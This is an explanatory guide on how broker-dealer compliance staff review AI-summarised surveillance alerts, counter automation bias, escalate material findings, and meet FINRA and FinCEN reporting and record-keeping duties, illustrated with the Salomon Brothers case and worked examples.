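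Her decision depends on what she finds there. If the representative had just written that the office phones were down, and the cell is a company phone that the firm records, she can listen to the call and close the alert. If the customer had just asked, "Did you move the money like we said?", the same three words look much more suspicious. If the phone is private, the most important part of the conversation isn't in any record, so she has no basis for clearing the alert and passes it to the supervisory owner, who can question the representative.

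The last alert involves a restricted stock, one that the firm's employees may not trade, usually because the firm may hold confidential information about the company. An employee bought 4,000 shares at $20 over three days in early May. On May 16 the company announced a merger, and the price rose to $26, for a paper gain of $24,000. The summary reads, "The purchases fit his history of buying in this sector. No communications with the deal team were found. The stock joined the restricted list on May 9."

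In this case the analyst needs to read nearly everything in the original. She should check the order times, his account history, any request he made for permission to trade, and the record of when the firm added the stock to the list. She also needs his messages and calls from the weeks before the purchases, and those of the people who knew about the merger. She needs all this because the allegation is serious, the firm has a duty to investigate promptly, and she would clear him if she relied on the summary as it stands.

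Each sentence of that summary could be true and still mislead. His history of buying in the sector might consist of two small purchases. "No communications were found" depends on which channels and dates the software searched, and he may have sat close enough to the deal team to talk in person. The May 9 date suggests that he didn't break the restriction, but it doesn't make the trades more innocent, because someone with inside information would want to buy before the stock went on the list. The trades could have an innocent explanation, such as an outside manager choosing them without consulting him, but the analyst would need to see the management agreement and the manager's own order records before accepting it.

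### Designing the review

For serious alerts, the analyst should read the source and record a provisional decision before the software shows her the summary. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this order. In the study, 278 Americans judged four products for a friend, using real Amazon reviews and AI summaries that the researchers had edited to be favourable or unfavourable. Half saw the summaries first and half saw the reviews first. The summaries influenced opinions much more when people read them first, while the reviews had about the same influence either way. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful, and often underestimated how much the summaries had swayed them.

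Results from shoppers considering dog leashes and garbage bags may not apply to supervisors, and other evidence on reading order is mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Wang and colleagues also found that product reviews could still displace an impression left by a summary, so reading the source second is far better than not reading it. But for the small share of alerts that are serious, reading the source first adds almost no work, so modest evidence is enough to justify it.

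Making a provisional decision before reading the AI summary won't completely protect an analyst from being misled by it. The dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered before they saw the AI's answer, and they still gave up 17 of their 48 right answers in cases where the AI was wrong. So the software should keep the provisional decision. If an analyst was going to escalate and changes her mind after reading the summary, a second person should read the source before the alert closes.

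A supervisor's written reason for closing an alert should quote the source. "Reviewed, no issue" could describe any alert, and a model can generate a longer version just as easily. "Repayment refers to a Treasury bill maturing in May; see his messages of March 4 and March 6" shows that she found the relevant passages. The software should check that the quoted words appear in the archive, but it shouldn't suggest which words to quote. A model's explanation of its output is a poor substitute for reading the source. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect.

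On-screen warnings can help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial of 72 physicians with AI training. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and its advice on three of them contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation derived from three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the trial couldn't separate the effects of the two cues.

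A surveillance firm should be wary of copying the traffic light. AI graders are poor at noticing omissions, so a summary that leaves out the guarantee might well get a green light, and the analyst would trust it more than if it had no light. Warnings based on logs are safer, such as "one call not transcribed" or "the firm has not tested summaries in this language".

Unannounced re-reading keeps analysts careful and measures what they miss. A firm can also run its own version of the trial in Pakistan. It takes 60 old alerts with known issues and gives analysts accurate summaries of 30 and summaries that omit the issue for the other 30, with the originals one click away. If the analysts escalate 27 of the first set and 12 of the second, the firm has learned that they mostly don't open the originals. Requiring them to open the thread would then do more good than a training course, since 20 hours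 of training didn't protect the physicians in the trial.

The firm has to budget time for full reading. In the earlier example, a firm with 5,500 alerts a day spends three minutes on each, or 275 hours in total. If full reading takes ten minutes, a quick closure takes one, and a tenth of the alerts meet the criteria for full reading, the daily total falls to about 174 hours. The saving disappears when the share reaches about 22%. A firm above that level may still be better off, because its analysts spend less time on newsletters and more on serious alerts, but it should know before it cuts the team that the total hours will rise. Managers can compare the budgeted times with the logs to find alerts that were closed too quickly for a full review, such as a forty-minute call closed in 90 seconds.

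Analysts also need the authority to overrule the summary without asking permission. Many systems will make it easier to agree than to disagree, perhaps requiring one click to accept the summary but a six-field form to escalate. The form should be equally long either way. A firm also encourages analysts to agree with the model if it sets targets for closures per hour or marks analysts down for escalations that come to nothing.

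### Uniform approval or review by risk

A public debate about how much people should review has begun in the comments on Notice 26-14. The comments concern retail communications, mostly advertising and social media, so they apply to surveillance only by analogy.

The commenter who argued that capture comes before review used to run compliance technology at a broker-dealer, and wants FINRA to state that AI should assist supervisory staff, not replace them. The commenter thinks that language models can't reliably evaluate slang, sarcasm, dialect or traders' idiom, and that ambiguous messages should therefore go to a qualified person by default.

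The factual claim is probably too strong for current models. The commenter cites no tests, and a recent model seems unlikely to take one of the commenter's examples, "I got murdered on that position," for a confession. The proposed default is still sensible, because the hard cases are phrases that a few people have agreed on in private, and a model can't learn those from general text. An outside reviewer doesn't know them either, so the reader has to be someone who knows the desk. Deciding which messages are ambiguous remains a problem. If the model decides, a coded message that reads like ordinary small talk will never reach a person.

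*Sean Mannello Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* argues against uniform advance approval. Mannello, a senior advertising supervision principal at the brokerage group Osaic, writes that in his experience the current rule often requires the same review for messages with very different levels of risk. He would have reviewers concentrate on recommendations, performance figures, complex products and promotional claims.

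In his letter *Re: Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), Sarthak Gupta, a model-risk practitioner writing in a personal capacity, goes further and argues that when a model drafts ten thousand communications, "reviewing any one of them is theater." He proposes that firms supervise the model instead, through testing before use, continuous monitoring and independent challenge.

That argument is persuasive for AI-written advertising, but only part of it applies to surveillance. When one system writes all the messages, a good test of the system is evidence about every message. In an alert queue, thousands of people with their own motives write the messages, and the model only describes what they wrote. Testing the model shows how often it would mention a guarantee, but not whether a particular representative gave one to a particular customer. Gupta's argument therefore supports testing the summariser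 heavily and sampling low-risk classes, but it doesn't justify leaving a serious alert unread.

Gupta's letter still proposes sending high-risk communications to a person and checking the rest by sampling, with a tested threshold for when someone must step in. The commenter who wants AI confined to an assistant's role would also let it rank and flag messages. So they disagree mainly about alerts that don't look serious but that nobody is sure about. A firm that wants to skip reading these alerts should have to show that doing so is safe, because it holds the data that could show whether it is.

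The evidence on over-reliance also counts against uniform approval. A principal who has to sign 500 items a day, nearly all of them harmless, is in much the same position as the radiologists after their ten good suggestions. He would do better to read 40 originals properly. But somebody has to choose the 40, and one commenter asks whether a firm must review every communication to sort it by risk or may rely on a documented sampling method. Notice 26-14 doesn't answer that. FINRA's 2026 oversight report likewise suggests that firms using AI agents consider where to place a "human in the loop", but doesn't specify where.

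## Escalate material findings and keep the record

An analyst who finds that a customer sent money to a representative's private account can't restrict the representative or repay the customer. She has to report the finding to people who can, and they have to act on it. Supervisors have faced penalties for knowing of a problem and doing nothing more about it.

### Salomon Brothers and the duty to follow up

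The best-known statement of the duty is the SEC's *In the Matter of John H. Gutfreund* (1992), a settled order and report about the investment bank Salomon Brothers. In February 1991, Paul Mozer, who ran Salomon's government trading desk, submitted a $3.15 billion bid at a US Treasury auction in the name of a customer who hadn't authorised it. On April 24, Mozer admitted this to his supervisor, John Meriwether, and said he had never done anything similar. Within a week the firm's president, chairman and chief legal officer knew too. The legal officer said the bid was criminal and the firm should report it.

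Meriwether, the president, the chairman and the legal officer agreed to tell the government, but nobody investigated Mozer or limited what he could do. He submitted another partly false bid on April 25, the day after his admission, and a third on May 22. The firm didn't tell the government until August 9. Meriwether thought the matter had passed to his superiors, the president thought Meriwether and the legal officer were handling it, the chairman thought the others were, and the legal officer expected the government to tell them how to investigate.

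The SEC found that Meriwether, the president and the chairman had failed reasonably to supervise Mozer. They settled without admitting or denying the findings, and each paid between $50,000 and $100,000. The chairman also agreed never to serve as chairman or chief executive of a securities firm again, and the other two accepted suspensions.

According to the SEC, supervisors who learn of misconduct must investigate it, look for other instances, and restrict the person in the meantime. They must also assign each task to a named individual. Even if they know only of a red flag, they can't rely on an employee's unverified word. At Salomon, Mozer assured Meriwether that his false bid was a one-off, but checking the paperwork for the February auction would have revealed a second false bid and fictitious trade tickets. An AI summary that reads "the representative confirmed this was a one-off" likewise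 gives a supervisor only the employee's unverified word.

The legal officer wasn't charged, but the SEC used his case to explain when lawyers and compliance staff count as supervisors. Their job title alone doesn't make them supervisors, but they can become supervisors if they have enough responsibility or authority to affect the employee's conduct, as he did once management brought him in to help decide its response. If management then ignores their advice, they should consider going to the board, resigning or telling a regulator.

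The duty applies even when nobody has confessed. Investment Executive's *SEC settles with former Saloman research executives* reports a later case against two supervisors of Jack Grubman, a Salomon Smith Barney telecom analyst whose research the SEC called fraudulent. According to the article, a New York Stock Exchange panel found that in 2000 and 2001 they had failed to respond adequately to red flags, including his unrealistically bullish ratings. Those ratings were in research the supervisors were responsible for. Merrill Lynch's uninvestigated alerts, described earlier, are a more recent example of warnings a firm didn't pursue.

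### Who needs to know

The analyst tells the supervisory owner what she read and quotes it. She doesn't have to decide whether it broke a rule. The supervisory owner decides on immediate restrictions and brings in compliance, which checks the representative's other customers and earlier alerts. Legal staff join if a crime may have occurred, evidence needs protecting or the firm may have to report the matter. Senior management should hear about anything that might need reporting, involves a senior person or shows that a control has failed.

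According to FINRA's *Rule 4530 Frequently Asked Questions*, a firm's procedures should at least identify who decides whether a violation has occurred and whether the firm must report it, state how senior that person is, and explain how staff escalate potential violations as well as confirmed ones.

Each handover should include the original messages. Otherwise the general counsel may be reading an AI summary of a compliance note, which is itself based on an analyst's reading of an earlier summary. The handover should also state who will do what by when. "Compliance to follow up" names no person or deadline, which is roughly the gap that Salomon's executives left. If the record says "Maria interviews the desk's clerk by Thursday", everyone can check on Friday whether it happened.

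### Writing criteria for a material finding

A finding is material if, under the firm's written criteria, it is serious enough that it must go to someone with authority to act on it. Any one of the example triggers below is enough to make a finding material.

| Criterion | Example trigger | Where the firm finds the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Customer harm | A private payment to an employee, or a likely loss above $5,000 | Messages, account and payment records |
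| Possible fraud or market abuse | A forged signature, or a purchase shortly before a merger announcement | Messages, forms, order records |
| Repetition | A second similar finding about the same person within a year | Case history |
| Seniority | A principal, desk head or executive is involved | Personnel records |
| Failure of a control | A dead feed, or a summary that omitted a critical fact | System logs, re-reading |

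A firm can start from FINRA's *4530. Reporting Requirements*, which describes the violations a firm must report. It must report an individual's conduct if it has widespread or potentially widespread impact, has a "significant monetary result", or involves multiple instances of a violation. It must report its own conduct on the same grounds, along with any material failure of its systems that involves numerous customers, multiple errors or significant sums. FINRA doesn't put a dollar figure on "significant". The firm's threshold for escalating findings internally should be lower than FINRA's, because whoever decides what to report needs to see the borderline cases.

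Some products also have the model give each alert a severity score. The score can't be the only trigger for escalation, because the thread the model is given often doesn't show repetition, seniority or a failed control. A model without background on the desk might give "same arrangement as last time" a 2 out of 10, and a score based on a summary will miss whatever the summary left out. Scores can also shift when the vendor updates the model, so a cut-off of 7 may fail to escalate alerts in May that it would have escalated in April. A firm can escalate an alert because its score is high, but it shouldn't hold back an alert that meets a written criterion because its score is low.

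### What the firm must report outside

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 3110(d), investigation | A trade that may involve insider trading or manipulation | Promptly |
| Rule 3110(d), reports by firms with investment banking business | Any such investigation opened during the quarter | Ten business days after the quarter ends |
| | An investigation that found a violation | Five business days after it is complete |
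| Rule 4530(b) | The firm has concluded, or reasonably should have, that a reportable violation occurred | Promptly, and within 30 calendar days |
| Rule 4530(a), complaints | A written customer complaint alleging theft, misappropriation or forgery | Promptly, and within 30 calendar days of when the firm knew or should have known |
| Rule 4530(a), discipline | The firm suspends or dismisses someone, or fines them more than $2,500 | The same |
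| Suspicious activity report | A suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more | 30 calendar days after initial detection, or up to 60 if there is no suspect |

The restricted-stock alert described earlier would fall under Rule 3110(d). If the firm does investment banking and opens an investigation in June, it must send FINRA a report by mid-July, signed by a senior officer, that names the security, the accounts and the people under review. If an analyst relies on a summary to close an alert before it becomes an investigation, the alert won't appear in that report.

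Customer complaints leave less room for judgement. FINRA counts text messages and tweets as written complaints, and a firm has to report a covered complaint even if the customer withdraws it the same day. It also has to send FINRA quarterly statistics on written complaints generally, by the 15th of the month after the quarter ends. If a summary turns "you stole my money" into "a concern about a transfer", the firm could fail to report the complaint and leave it out of the quarterly statistics.

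Firms file suspicious activity reports (SARs) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that collects reports of possible financial crime. The eCFR's *§ 1023.320 Reports by brokers or dealers in securities of suspicious transactions* requires a firm to file when it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that a transaction involves illegal funds, evades reporting rules, has no apparent lawful purpose or uses the firm to facilitate a crime. If the matter needs immediate attention, such as ongoing money laundering, the firm must also telephone law enforcement at once.

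The SAR rule has an exception for violations of securities law or self-regulatory rules by the firm or its staff, if the firm appropriately reports them to the SEC or a self-regulatory organization. The firm must keep a record of its decision to rely on the exception. Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026) describes proposed changes to firms' anti-money-laundering programmes, which don't include reforms to SAR reporting.

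### If a summary sits unread for three weeks

Suppose a model writes on Monday, March 2, "The representative asked the customer to wire $40,000 to his personal account." Nobody opens the summary or the thread until March 23. None of the three rules mentions AI summaries, so the firm has to work out its deadlines from wording meant for other situations.

For the SAR, existing guidance favours the later date. FinCEN's *Answers to Frequently Asked Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Questions* says the filing period starts when the organisation, through its review or otherwise, knows or has reason to suspect that the activity is suspicious. BankersOnline's *Date of “Initial Detection” and the 30-Day SAR Clock* reproduces guidance that initial detection isn't necessarily the date of an automated alert or of an employee's first look at the transaction. On that reading, the 30 days start no earlier than March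 23, and the firm has until at least April 22.

That guidance dealt with systems that flag unusual transactions. An earlier version, excerpted by BankersOnline, gives the examples of inheritances and property sales, which look odd only until someone checks. A sentence about a customer wiring money to an employee's private account leaves much less to find out. An examiner could argue that the firm had reason to suspect on March 2, which would make the report due on April 1. The firm could reply that models fabricate, so it had no sound reason to suspect until a person had checked the thread. Both arguments are inferences, but the guidance seems to support the firm's somewhat better.

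Winning that argument wouldn't excuse the delay. FinCEN's guidance also requires a firm to begin its review promptly after identifying unusual activity that warrants investigation, and to finish within a reasonable time, according to Civic Research Institute's *Money Laundering, Terrorism and Financial Institutions*. A firm that leaves such activity in an unread queue for three weeks probably hasn't begun its review promptly.

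Under Rule 4530(b), the 30 days instead run from when the firm concluded, or reasonably should have concluded, that a violation occurred. FINRA judges when the firm should have concluded this by what a reasonable person would conclude from the available facts. A firm that is still gathering facts doesn't yet have to report, but it can't intentionally or negligently delay gathering them. If the investigation takes 11 days from March 23, the firm reaches its conclusion on April 3 and must report by May 3. If FINRA thinks the investigation should have begun on March 2, the firm should have reached its conclusion on March 13 and reported by April 12.

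The date is earliest for a written complaint of theft, because the firm must report the complaint whether or not the allegation is true. Once the complaint is in the firm's own system, the firm would struggle to argue that it couldn't have known about it. FINRA doesn't require a firm to report a complaint it has only heard about from a third party, but expects the firm to ask for a copy and review it.

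Suppose the summary leaves the warning out and reads only "they discussed a payment". An analyst closes the alert on March 2, and a re-reader finds the request for $40,000 on June 8, in a message the firm already had. FINRA's guidance doesn't specify whether an unread message is an "available fact", so the answer probably depends on why nobody read it. If the detection software had flagged the message and the analyst could have opened it in seconds, the firm has a weak case for saying it couldn't have known. Its case is stronger if the message was among millions that a well-designed system had reasonably left unread. A firm can't safely rely on not having looked, because FINRA's *Regulatory Events Reporting* lists inadequate email surveillance among its findings on firms that didn't report what they should have.

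For the SAR, the firm can argue that it first detected the problem on June 8, while an examiner might say that a competent review in March would have given it reason to suspect. Either way, someone at the firm knows by June 8, so the firm should file as soon as it can, and no later than July 8.

A firm can avoid these arguments most simply by counting from the earliest arguable date. If it treats March 2 as the start, it still has a month to investigate, provided somebody opens the thread that week. It can give reviewers one business day to read any summary that mentions theft, forgery or private payments, and alert a manager if they miss that deadline. The deadline won't help with warnings the summary omits, so reviewers need to read the detection software's own alert reasons within the same time.

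### The same alert, handled promptly

On the morning of March 2, the analyst opens the thread and finds that the customer has already replied, "Sent the $40,000 to your account like you said." By noon she has sent both messages to the supervisory owner and compliance.

That afternoon, compliance stops the routine deletion of the representative's messages, call recordings and account records. It also saves the summary and its log, and asks the technology department to copy his firm laptop. It does this before anyone questions him, because once he knows, he could delete any texts on his own phone. Before the end of the day, the supervisory owner blocks the representative from moving customer money and has a colleague take his customers' calls. Waiting for a weekly committee would be risky, given that Mozer submitted another false bid the day after confessing. The restriction applies even though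 the representative may have done nothing wrong, since the customer might be his brother repaying a loan.

On March 3, the general counsel assigns the investigation to a compliance officer from another branch. She obtains payment records, interviews his assistant, contacts his other customers and re-reads the originals of his closed alerts. The customer, who had thought he was buying a bond, emails on March 4, "Then he stole my money." This email is a complaint, which the firm must report by April 3 and include in its quarterly statistics by April 15.

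By March 13, the investigator has found two more customers who each sent the employee $25,000. The general counsel and chief compliance officer conclude that he misappropriated $90,000 and write down which records they relied on. The firm dismisses him on March 16.

The firm must report the dismissal under Rule 4530 by April 15, unless it discloses the dismissal on Form U5, the notice a firm files when a registered person leaves. FINRA doesn't require a second report of the same conclusion under 4530(b). The complaint is a related but separate event, so reporting the dismissal doesn't cover it.

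Counting cautiously from March 2, the firm should file the SAR by April 1. It might instead rely on the exception for staff violations, but that exception covers only securities law and self-regulatory rules, and taking customers' money may break other laws. If the firm relies on the exception and waits until April 15 to report the dismissal, it will have reported to nobody by April 1. Filing the SAR is safer. If the firm doesn't file, it should at least have counsel confirm that the exception applies, and it should send FINRA the dismissal report before April 1.

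### When the supervisory owner is implicated

Suppose the representative had also written, "Tom's fine with it as long as he gets his share," and Tom is the supervisory owner. Ordinary routing would send the alert to Tom. FINRA bars people from supervising themselves, and it also requires procedures reasonably designed to stop conflicts of interest from compromising supervision, including conflicts that arise from a person's position or the revenue they bring in.

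The procedures therefore need a second escalation route, set up in advance, to someone who doesn't report to Tom. Software can check whether a thread names the supervisory owner, but it may miss a nickname or "the boss", so the analyst must also be able to bypass him herself. The firm should remove his access to the case file and check that he can't see the case through a search tool or a monthly AI digest. At a firm too small to have an uninvolved executive, outside counsel may be the only practical choice.

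FinCEN addresses the extreme case where the suspicious activity involves the president or a director who would normally be told of a SAR. The firm should depart from its policy by not telling that person, document why, and inform senior people who aren't involved.

### What to keep

The firm needs enough of a record to reconstruct what the reviewer saw and why she decided as she did. For a summarised alert, that means:

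- the original messages or trades, with attachments and a digital fingerprint
- the alert reason, and the summary exactly as it appeared on screen
- the versions of the model and prompt, and the text the model received
- which originals the reviewer opened and for how long
- her provisional decision, her final decision, and her reasons
- any override of the summary or its score
- the times at which the system raised the alert, the model wrote the summary, a person first opened it, and someone made each decision

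The rules require only part of this list. Besides the evidence of review described earlier, FINRA requires the firm to keep its correspondence and internal messages for the period in SEC Rule 17a-4(b), normally three years, and to be able to identify who reviewed them. FINRA's 2026 oversight report only suggests keeping prompt logs and recording model versions.

Whether surveillance summaries and prompts are records under Rule 17a-4 is unsettled. In *FINRA Doesn't Need the SEC's Permission. Neither Does Your Next Examination*, the consultant O'Connell argues that AI outputs used in client-facing activities are business communications and must be preserved like email. Surveillance summaries aren't client-facing, so his argument doesn't settle the question. The case for treating a summary as a record is strongest when an analyst emails it to a principal, which makes it part of an internal communication,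 or when she closes an alert because of it, which makes it part of the evidence of her review. The case is weakest for a draft that nobody saw.

A firm that can't determine whether it must keep AI summaries can keep them anyway. At about 1,000 characters each, summaries of 5,500 alerts a day take up less than 1.5 gigabytes a year. The firm can't count on regenerating them later, because the output varies. The logs could show that a warning went unread for three weeks, which will worry some lawyers, but without them the firm would have trouble proving that somebody read a warning the same day.

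A SAR changes how long the firm must keep the file and who may see it. The firm must keep the SAR and the original or business-record equivalent of its supporting documents for five years from filing, according to the eCFR. For an alert, this includes the messages themselves, not just the summary. Mondaq's *New FinCEN FAQs Clarify Certain SAR Filing Requirements* reports that a firm that decides not to file has no duty to document that decision, although FinCEN has encouraged firms to do so. The firm must still record its review of the alert under Rule 3110.

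Under the rules in the eCFR, a SAR and any information that would reveal its existence are confidential. The firm may discuss the underlying facts, as long as nobody involved in the transaction learns that it filed a report. AI tools make accidental disclosure easier. If an analyst writes "SAR filed" in a disposition note, a model that later summarises the representative's history for his manager could repeat it. The firm should keep SAR drafts and filing decisions in a separate system that the summarising tool can't search. Sending them to an outside model vendor might itself be a disclosure, so counsel should approve that first.

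### After a missed issue

When a re-reader finds a serious issue in a closed alert, the firm has to address both the misconduct and the control that missed it. A law-firm article in the National Law Review describes a duty to establish a material problem's root cause, its extent and any harm to customers. The article covers employee misconduct, but the same questions apply to a failed control.

In the June example, the cause could be the summary that left out the request for money, a rule that let the analyst close payment alerts without opening them, or both. Someone should tell the model's owner about the error the same day, leaving out names and any mention of a SAR. The owner can then reproduce the error and decide whether to suspend summaries for that kind of alert.

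Meanwhile, the firm rereads similar closed alerts, starting with the same representative's. It has to search the source text to find them, because the summaries may have omitted payments. Suppose the same model and prompt versions summarized 1,400 closed alerts whose source text mentions a payment or transfer. Reading all the originals, at three minutes each, takes 70 hours. A random sample would be quicker and would fairly estimate how often the error occurred, but it would leave most of the affected customers unidentified. If the firm finds the same error under an older version, it extends the search to that version's alerts.

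The firm should record every such miss in its fault log and report it to whoever prepares the annual report to senior management, even if the customer lost nothing. The firm probably wouldn't have to report a single omission to FINRA as its own violation. But if the re-reading shows that the summaries omitted complaints from hundreds of customers, the firm may have violated Rule 3110 through a material failure of its systems, and Rule 4530(b) could require it to report the violation.
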